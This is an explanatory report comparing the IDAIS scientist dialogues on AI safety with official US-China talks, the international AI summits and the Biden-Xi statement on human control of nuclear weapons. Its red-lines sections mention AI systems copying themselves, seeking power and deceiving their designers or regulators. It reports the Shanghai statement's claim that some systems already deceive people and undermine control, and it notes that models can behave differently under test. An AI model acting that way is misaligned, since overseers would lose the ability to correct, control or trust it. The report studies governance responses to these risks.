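# Track II dialogues on AI safety compared with official US-China AI talks and international summits

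## What unofficial scientist dialogues are, and what IDAIS agreed

Since 2019, Western and Chinese experts have met unofficially to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments began holding summits on AI safety in November 2023, when officials from China, the United States and other countries gathered at Bletchley Park in England. American and Chinese officials have since held talks of their own. The official and unofficial meetings differ in who attends and what the participants can promise, but they address much the same worries. People may use AI to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or they may become unable to correct or stop an AI system, which specialists call loss of control.

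The best-known unofficial series on these dangers is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought Western and Chinese scientists together since October 2023.

### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats and scholars sort talks between countries into tracks. In Track I, officials speak for their governments. In Track II, private experts meet unofficially and cannot commit their governments to anything. In Track 1.5, officials join the private experts but attend in a personal capacity. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses much the same definitions for US-China talks about AI, and cites as an example the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, by Peter Jones, describes a field without an agreed definition, where some people think a strict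 one would get in the way and others fear that the lack of one leaves room for amateurs.

In an unofficial dialogue, a computer scientist can float a proposal before any ministry has a view on it, admit that the other side has a point, and later drop the idea. Officials have less freedom because they work from instructions, and the other side may read a stray remark as a change of position. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to protect the scientists' freedom. It suggests a Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, and recommends that the group work together on technical questions instead of bargaining. If the main group deadlocks, organisers can split it into smaller ones. The paper accepts that a summit of governments may inevitably involve more negotiation.

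However, the experts cannot make any of it happen. They can publish a statement and brief whichever officials will see them, but they cannot sign a treaty, pay for a testing institute or fine a company that ignores the rules, as a government can.

Unofficial talks also carry dangers, and Guest and Williams examine two. Participants may pass on knowledge that helps a rival build offensive systems, or they may reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Guest and Williams therefore list safer subjects, including red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that nobody should allow an AI system to have or show.

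Guest and colleagues expect that in US-China dialogues, participants from Chinese institutions will have closer government connections than their American counterparts, and they warn that this may limit what Chinese participants can say. These connections may also give them easier access to government ministries.

### How ideas reach governments

Scholars of Track II use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas from unofficial talks into official policy or texts. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compares four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem, examining what they contributed to official negotiations and which strategies they used to pass on their results. *Transfer 2.0* (Çuhadar and Paffenholz, 2020) argues that the concept also applies to other ways of taking part in peace negotiations.

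An idea from an unofficial dialogue can reach a government when a participant joins a delegation or briefs a minister, or when a civil servant saves a published statement and uses it later in drafting. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023), a study that covers the wars in Yemen and Syria, devotes an appendix to the problems of tracking such transfer. Confidentiality makes tracking harder, because it lets participants speak freely but also removes the record of who persuaded whom. Governments also have little reason to disclose that they borrowed an idea from a foreign professor.

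The usual Cold War example is Pugwash. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto calling on scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences that followed with influencing the partial ban on nuclear tests, the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and on missile defences, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is unclear how much the scientists contributed to each treaty. Washington and Moscow concluded the test ban in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and had strong reasons of their own. Pugwash's Soviet members also had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

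### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the event with the Ditchley Foundation and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell heads. One purpose of this first meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes", according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

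The scientists held their first dialogue at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Those dates come from *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), a notice from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang led. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* also gives Ditchley Park as the venue, as does the original press release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). IDAIS dates the meeting 31 October on its website because CHAI issued the release that day, but the release itself placed the meeting "earlier this month". Gardels puts the dialogue at Bletchley Park, probably because the names are similar and Bletchley Park hosted the British government's summit on 1 and 2 November.

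Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop the first dialogue, went on to found the Safe AI Forum, which now organises the series. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (FAR.AI, 2025) reports that the forum started in 2023 as a FAR.AI project and has since become an independent non-profit. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Heide also wrote the advice to organisers described above with two others, and it came out on the same day as the first IDAIS statement, so the advice is a fair guide to what the organisers had in mind.

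A dialogue lasts two to four days. Scientists and governance specialists discuss the risks and draft a consensus statement. At the three meetings after the first, they also presented the statement to policymakers, and in China to company executives as well. Signing is optional. More than 20 people attended the Ditchley Park meeting, and 19 signed its statement. Most signatories are academics, but Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing in March 2024. The Venice signatories that September included Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Because a serving official signed, the Venice meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than the phrase "scientists' dialogue" suggests. Other signatories, such as Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy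 of Sciences, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, have held official advisory posts.

The Beijing meeting brought the scientists closest to the Chinese state in the first year. Its partner was the Beijing Academy of AI, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation with central and municipal funding. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in FAR.AI's report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The report names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, but none of the officials. It shows that the scientists had access to Chinese officials, but not whether the officials took the proposals any further.

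### Four statements

The Oxford statement, named after the city near Ditchley Park, mostly proposes domestic regulations. It calls for governments to require registration of AI models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine the developers of the most advanced models. The statement also calls for "clear red lines" without naming any. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. It asks leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

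Five months later, the group wrote down the red lines at a meeting in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and the signatories called the list non-exhaustive.

| Red line | No AI system should … |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
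| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the biological or chemical weapons convention |
| Cyberattacks | have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" either its likelihood or its capability of crossing any of the four lines above |

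The ban on replication covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. The wording of the list affects how it could be enforced. The scientists banned power seeking as conduct, but for replication, cyberattacks and deception they banned the ability itself, so a system could violate those bans without ever having misbehaved. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the thresholds for others to set.

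To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories proposed that countries register models and training runs above set thresholds and adopt regulations that meet a common global standard. An international audit would check those regulations, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

The September 2024 meeting in Venice focused on making that workable. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued there, set out three processes. For emergency preparedness, each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are preset warning signs that call for action.

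Under the safety assurance framework, experts first set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing. If a model is above them, the developer must submit a safety case before deployment. The signatories define a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, and monitoring continues after deployment.

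Verification, the last of the three, is a problem that unofficial scientists can work on. Governments need it solved because a state will not keep a promise about AI if it cannot tell whether its rival is keeping the same promise. The signatories wanted new international funds to develop methods that let a state check a developer's claims, and eventually another state's, without exposing secrets. They mentioned independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. In the text that Gardels printed after the meeting, the eventual target for the funds was a third of AI research and development, where the final statement has "a significant fraction".

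Earlier statements had treated loss of control largely as a future risk. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing systems already show both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety and control efforts, and they gave examples of AI systems deceiving people. They asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, including evaluations before deployment and monitoring afterwards. They also called for red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, found in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of the content echoed earlier texts. However, the Shanghai statement framed the red lines as actions that AI must never take, which is narrower than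 the earlier Beijing statement's bans on abilities and probably easier to check.

The Shanghai participants, too, met senior Chinese officials. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the signatories, also met separately that month with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and with a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the government's published accounts of the meetings do not list the specific risks discussed. A fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

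### A test of influence

Ya-Qin Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, said at the time of the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. FAR.AI published his remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, asserts that unofficial statements such as the Ditchley and Beijing texts have "informed" later official negotiations. Neither claim is accompanied by an example of a specific clause that a government adopted.

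Five questions help to check such claims.

1. Is the shared idea specific, or would anyone concerned about AI have written it?
2. Did the unofficial version come first?
3. Is there a known route, such as a signatory who advised the drafters or a meeting where scientists handed over the text?
4. Did an official acknowledge the debt?
5. Is there a likelier source?

When a government declaration resembles an earlier statement by scientists, the resemblance is very little evidence of influence if the idea is common. For example, scientists might write in March, "Humans must remain in control of advanced AI," and a group of governments might declare in September, "We affirm that AI should stay under human control." The ministers' own advisers could have supplied that idea. If both texts had included a requirement that companies report any self-copying system within 72 hours, the match would need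 an explanation.

Some of these answers matter more than others. If the idea is vague or the official version came first, the case for influence fails. A known route shows only that influence was possible. Silence from officials weakens the case but does not disprove it, because governments seldom credit outsiders.

The question about likelier sources is the hardest to answer for IDAIS, because its participants drew on ideas already in circulation. In October 2023, Guest and colleagues offered organisers a plan that combined licences for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before deployment and the tracking of computing clusters. They took it largely from two papers published earlier that year. Much of the Oxford statement is similar, so an official who wrote something like it may have read those papers instead. Ideas also entered China in other ways. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes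 the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as a victory for Chinese policy entrepreneurs who had long warned of catastrophic risks. Some IDAIS participants belong to the same circles, which makes it even harder to tell which conversation influenced officials.

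## The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits set beside the IDAIS statements

Britain opened a series of government summits on AI in November 2023, one day after IDAIS published its first statement. South Korea and Britain hosted the second together in May 2024, France followed in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Each summit ended with at least one declaration. The declarations are not legally binding, but officials agreed on their wording, so readers can compare what governments accepted with what the IDAIS scientists had proposed.

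### What the governments signed

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union (EU) adopted a joint declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies while accepting that national approaches may differ, and to support an international network of safety research.

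On the second day a smaller group met without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten AI companies, agreed that it was important for governments and developers to work together.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul on 21 May 2024. It appears with the summit's other government texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders called for cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and in an annex they said they aimed to build a network for the science of AI safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence here is little evidence of its views.

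The ministers met on 22 May, about a week after American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and an EU representative signed a longer statement. They planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks from an AI model would be severe, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Independent reported that China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign.

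Companies made firmer promises than governments. Sixteen companies, including nine American and one Chinese, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and set thresholds beyond which it would consider the risks intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines two months earlier. That may help explain why a Chinese developer joined, but not why the 15 other companies accepted the same text.

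The American position changed in Paris. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries backed a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories wanted a global dialogue on governance and warned against market concentration, but did not set the thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

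At the New Delhi summit, China and the United States once again endorsed the same text, the Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which lists 89 endorsing countries and organisations. The declaration deals mostly with access to AI and economic growth, endorses only voluntary initiatives and does not mention loss of control.

| Text | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
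| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | No | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 21 May 2024 | No (not invited) | Yes |
| Seoul company commitments | 21 May 2024 | One company | Nine companies |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | No | Yes |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

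The two governments therefore endorsed the same text only twice, and both times it was a general one.

### The red lines and the Seoul ministerial statement

The IDAIS Oxford statement probably had little influence on the Bletchley Declaration. IDAIS published it the day before the summit opened, when the declaration was probably almost finished. The two texts share ideas, such as the danger of losing control of AI, but these were already common, and British officials could have found them elsewhere. They had consulted hundreds of people in the months before the summit, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website.

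At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS scientists agreed on five red lines for AI. Ten weeks later, ministers at the Seoul summit described capabilities that could create severe risks, and several of these matched the red lines.

| Subject | Scientists in Beijing | Ministers in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, and no breach of the biological or chemical weapons convention | Severe risk if AI could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons |
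| Replication | No copying or improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Severe risk from replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" |
| Deception | No ability to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other red lines | Severe risk if AI could evade human oversight through "manipulation and deception" |
| Cyberattacks | No ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Absent from the passage |
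| Power seeking | No action to increase its own power unduly | Absent from the passage |

The IDAIS scientists wrote prohibitions, whereas the Seoul ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by some models without suitable safeguards. Under the ministers' wording, a model with a dangerous ability remains acceptable if its safeguards work. The ministers never used the scientists' term "red lines", although it appears in the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. When they addressed weapons, the ministers left out nuclear arms and anything that governments themselves might build.

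Judged by the five questions, most of the shared ideas are too general to be strong evidence, but the replication clause is specific. Both texts contain the phrase "without explicit human approval", and the scientists used it first.

The ministers at Seoul also heard about the red lines directly from Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, one of ten organisations invited from universities and civil society. He told their session that scientists in Beijing had reached consensus on five red lines, and he singled out deception and autonomous replication, the two that appear in the ministers' passage on human oversight. However, the statement is dated the day of the session, and officials normally settle such a text before their ministers arrive. If the red lines influenced the drafters, they more likely read them in the weeks before the session.

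In his speech, Tse also asked for an international scientific report to cover chemistry as well as biology in its section on dangerous science. The ministers' statement does mention chemical weapons, but this may not reflect his influence, because diplomats have discussed chemical and biological weapons together for decades and the ministers cited the treaties against both.

No official credited IDAIS in the Seoul texts, and their list of dangers has more likely sources. In October 2023 OpenAI had named "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the catastrophic risks it would track. The ministers used that exact term, whereas the scientists had written of a system that could "copy or improve itself". Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 had already treated early signs of self-replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. British officials knew of such policies, because before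 Bletchley they had encouraged the leading developers to publish them. The British government's background paper for that summit also discussed loss of control and the abilities that might lead to it.

The ministers most likely took the dangers they named from the companies and British preparatory work. The scientists may have supplied the qualifying phrase about human approval, though a drafter could have thought of it independently.

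Ideas may also have passed from the summits to IDAIS. The companies accepted risk thresholds in May 2024, and that September in Venice, IDAIS built its safety assurance framework around early-warning thresholds. The ministers at Seoul referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, and the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai used almost the same pair of words a year later. By then officials, developers and scientists shared a vocabulary, so similar wording is weaker evidence that one group influenced another.

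### What no summit adopted

The summits left out the proposals that would have placed the heaviest obligations on states. In both its Oxford and Beijing statements, IDAIS asked governments to make developers register their most powerful models, but no summit text contains this requirement. The closest equivalent is the companies' commitment at Seoul to share sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A government that relies on this learns only what a developer chooses to disclose, and it may never hear of a developer that did not sign.

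No summit took up the international audit that the scientists proposed in Beijing or the verification funds they proposed in Venice. The ministers at Seoul accepted a role in promoting "credible external evaluations", but only for models developed in their own jurisdictions. The companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. None of these commitments would help the United States or China find out whether the other's laboratories were keeping their promises.

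Timing explains a little of this. The Venice statement came after Bletchley and Seoul, so only the Paris and New Delhi summits could have used it, and by then the hosts had other priorities. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers traced a shift from governance to commerce back to Paris. At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control in the corridors more urgently than ever, yet it did not make it into the official outcome.

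But the early proposals, including registration, were available in time for Seoul. They probably failed because they would burden governments. Registration requires a law and an agency to enforce it, and developers may resist both. Verification between states means letting foreigners examine something that each side regards as a strategic asset. Scientists have continued to make such proposals, and the later *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged an international agreement on red lines that are "clear and verifiable".

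### The route through people

IDAIS scientists have a much more secure place in the evidence reviews that governments commission. At Bletchley, the participating governments backed a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, published in interim form before the Seoul summit and in full in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio's three co-convenors of the first IDAIS meeting, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang.

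The leaders at Seoul named the report and said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". No IDAIS statement has received similar recognition in a summit text. Bengio was already one of the world's best-known AI researchers when the dialogues began, and the British government could have chosen him without them. The overlap in people shows that officials trusted the same scientists, and it gave those scientists a regular way to reach governments.

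The report also has limits that IDAIS does not. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to comment on drafts of the 2026 edition. These experts gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers kept control of the content. In exchange, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It can warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so that dangerous abilities may go undetected, but it cannot tell governments to ban such models. That warning is close to the fear behind the IDAIS red line on deception.

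This restraint largely explains why governments agree on findings more easily than on proposals. A minister can accept that a model may behave differently under test without agreeing to license it, inspect it or let a foreign auditor see it. Governments with opposing policies can therefore support the same assessment. To agree on mandatory registration, they would have to decide who will pay and who will have power over whom. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which had to choose in 2026 whether to recommend policies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined because recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The paper also summarises a private discussion whose participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because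 of the two reports.

Even so, a government can welcome the evidence but still leave it out of a declaration. In a foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" safety commitments. The declaration from the New Delhi summit, which India hosted later that month, included neither.

The Singapore Consensus involves a similar bargain. Singapore's government convened scientists, companies and officials in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. All four IDAIS convenors sit on the steering committee, along with Tse and an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The contributors to the second edition include staff of Chinese and American developers, several governments' AI safety bodies and the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. They took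 part in a personal capacity, so the exchange is best described as Track 1.5.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It covers some of the same subjects as the IDAIS statements, including loss of control and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents, but treats them as topics for research or cooperation and places no duty on states. Its chapter on verification is about checking whether an AI system works as its designers specified, not whether a rival government has kept its commitments.

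### A Chinese test: the Global AI Governance Action Plan

A plan controlled by the Chinese government offers a chance to test the scientists' influence outside the summits. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* dates the Shanghai dialogue to 22 to 25 July 2025. On 26 July the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai, issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The scientists had met senior Chinese officials that week, so they had a possible way to influence the plan.

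The Shanghai statement could not have shaped a national plan in a single day. The earlier IDAIS statements had been public for long enough, but the plan has little in common with their most distinctive proposals. Its safety section, which *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* quotes in part, begins with timely risk assessment and "targeted prevention and response measures". It then covers subjects such as data security, interpretability and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It also supports sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies, which the Venice signatories also wanted, but governments make similar plans for many other technologies. There is no list of red lines and no scheme for checking whether other states comply.

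ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body, describes the plan as building on the Chinese government's own Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping announced that initiative on 18 October 2023, the day the first IDAIS meeting opened. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes the initiative's support for discussing an international institution to govern AI within the UN. Beijing had therefore supported discussing such an institution almost two weeks before IDAIS published its first statement.

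China's interest in such a body also differs from the scientists'. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials have presented it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, whereas the Venice signatories wanted a body to connect national safety authorities. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that Beijing backed its new AI safety association mainly to gain a part in global discussions, and that Beijing's immediate priority was economic growth.

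Chinese leaders also had domestic advisers on these dangers. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the July conference that self-improving AI systems could escape human control. If later Chinese plans give more attention to loss of control, Zheng's access to the Politburo will be at least as plausible an explanation as a dialogue with foreign scientists.

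## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the United States and China had agreed on anything about AI and nuclear weapons. American and Chinese security experts had already reached the same position in a Track II dialogue, as the dialogue's American leader has since pointed out.

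### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run the dialogue since October 2019. Most of its participants come from diplomacy, defence and security research, whereas IDAIS participants are mainly computer scientists.

At a public discussion in January 2025, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings proposed the Track II talks after a conference session on AI in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set them up on the American side, said he had worried about an arms race between two governments that trusted each other little and hardly discussed AI. He also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and later spread to other countries,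 and he hoped norms on AI would do the same.

The teams met in Beijing and Munich and then, because of the pandemic, online. They kept their findings confidential until December 2020, when the heads of the two institutions published them in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). The experts had considered whether some targets and some kinds of training data should be off limits for AI-enabled weapons. Both teams affirmed that the talks should continue and that such weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, but the points they affirmed did not include human control of nuclear decisions.

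The participants used several methods to get past prepared positions. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole valued these because a country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners itself. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote hypothetical crises in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without identifying which country owned it. Her first scenario included nuclear weapons, and she found the group ready to discuss them. Later, Americans and Chinese played war games on the same team.

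The experts also found that they were using the same words for different things, so they began a glossary. In February 2024, at their ninth meeting, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, which showed where the two sides differed, but they did not write shared definitions. The glossary came out that August.

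Brookings disclosed the agreement on nuclear weapons on 5 April 2024, in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Both teams agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings said the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss these subjects directly. It did not say when the experts had reached the agreement.

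The dialogue had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a CISS report on AI in China and the US (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao said that new sanctions made meetings harder and that the state of US-China relations had limited the group's progress.

### The official talks in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The day before, TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that American officials were stressing that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation.

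The two governments published separate readouts and no joint statement. The White House issued the *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China's foreign ministry released its readout on social media, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
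| Other bodies represented | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration; National Development and Reform Commission; the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Main points in its readout | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy; the two countries should keep lines of communication open | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair; the UN should lead on global governance |
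| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on AI |

Both governments called the discussion constructive. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by the Singaporean research institute RSIS, interprets China's complaint about restrictions as a reference to export controls. American officials had come to discuss risk and safety, while Chinese officials also wanted to discuss these controls, which were limiting China's access to advanced technology. According to RSIS, the delegates were mid-level officials, and neither government had expected a tangible outcome.

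The two sides did not hold a second round under Biden. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, during which the unofficial dialogue continued.

Assessments of the Geneva talks differ. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in the Track II dialogue, called the official attempt "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He thought diplomats had prepared badly, so the delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results, but wrote that the two sides had identified critical risks that needed further work.

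MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

The contrast between American experts and Chinese politicians is too simple, and the lists of delegates only partly support it. A diplomat led the Chinese side, which included a party office for foreign affairs, but also the ministries for science and for industry and information technology, and the agency that regulates the internet. Chhabra and Center were themselves officials of the White House and the State Department. The lists don't show who spoke or how much they knew, so the Chinese specialists may have said little.

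MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Neither readout mentions such uses, and neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. Hass's explanation fits the readouts better.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Each government put almost the same sentence into its own readout of the meeting, and the presidents did not sign a document.

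In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed" the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same phrase but with the verb "stressed". In both English versions, the surrounding paragraph mentions AI but the sentence itself does not. In the Chinese-language version, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear clause ends a longer sentence about governing AI.

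The American readout goes further in other respects. According to it, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and agreed that the military should develop AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout contains only the call for more international cooperation and for "AI for good for all", which also appears in the American one. The word "responsible" may partly explain the difference. A year earlier, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had explained in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* that China often resists the term in discussions of military technology because it considers it politically charged.

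The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons is narrower than the policy the United States had already adopted for itself. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for the steps that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out. The statement is also narrower than the text governments negotiated at a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. Fortune (2024) reported that China had not signed that text.

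| Text | What humans must control | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use | None; this was American policy |
| Track II agreement, public in April 2024 | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" | Chinese experts agreed |
| Seoul summit on military AI, September 2024 | "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" | China did not sign |
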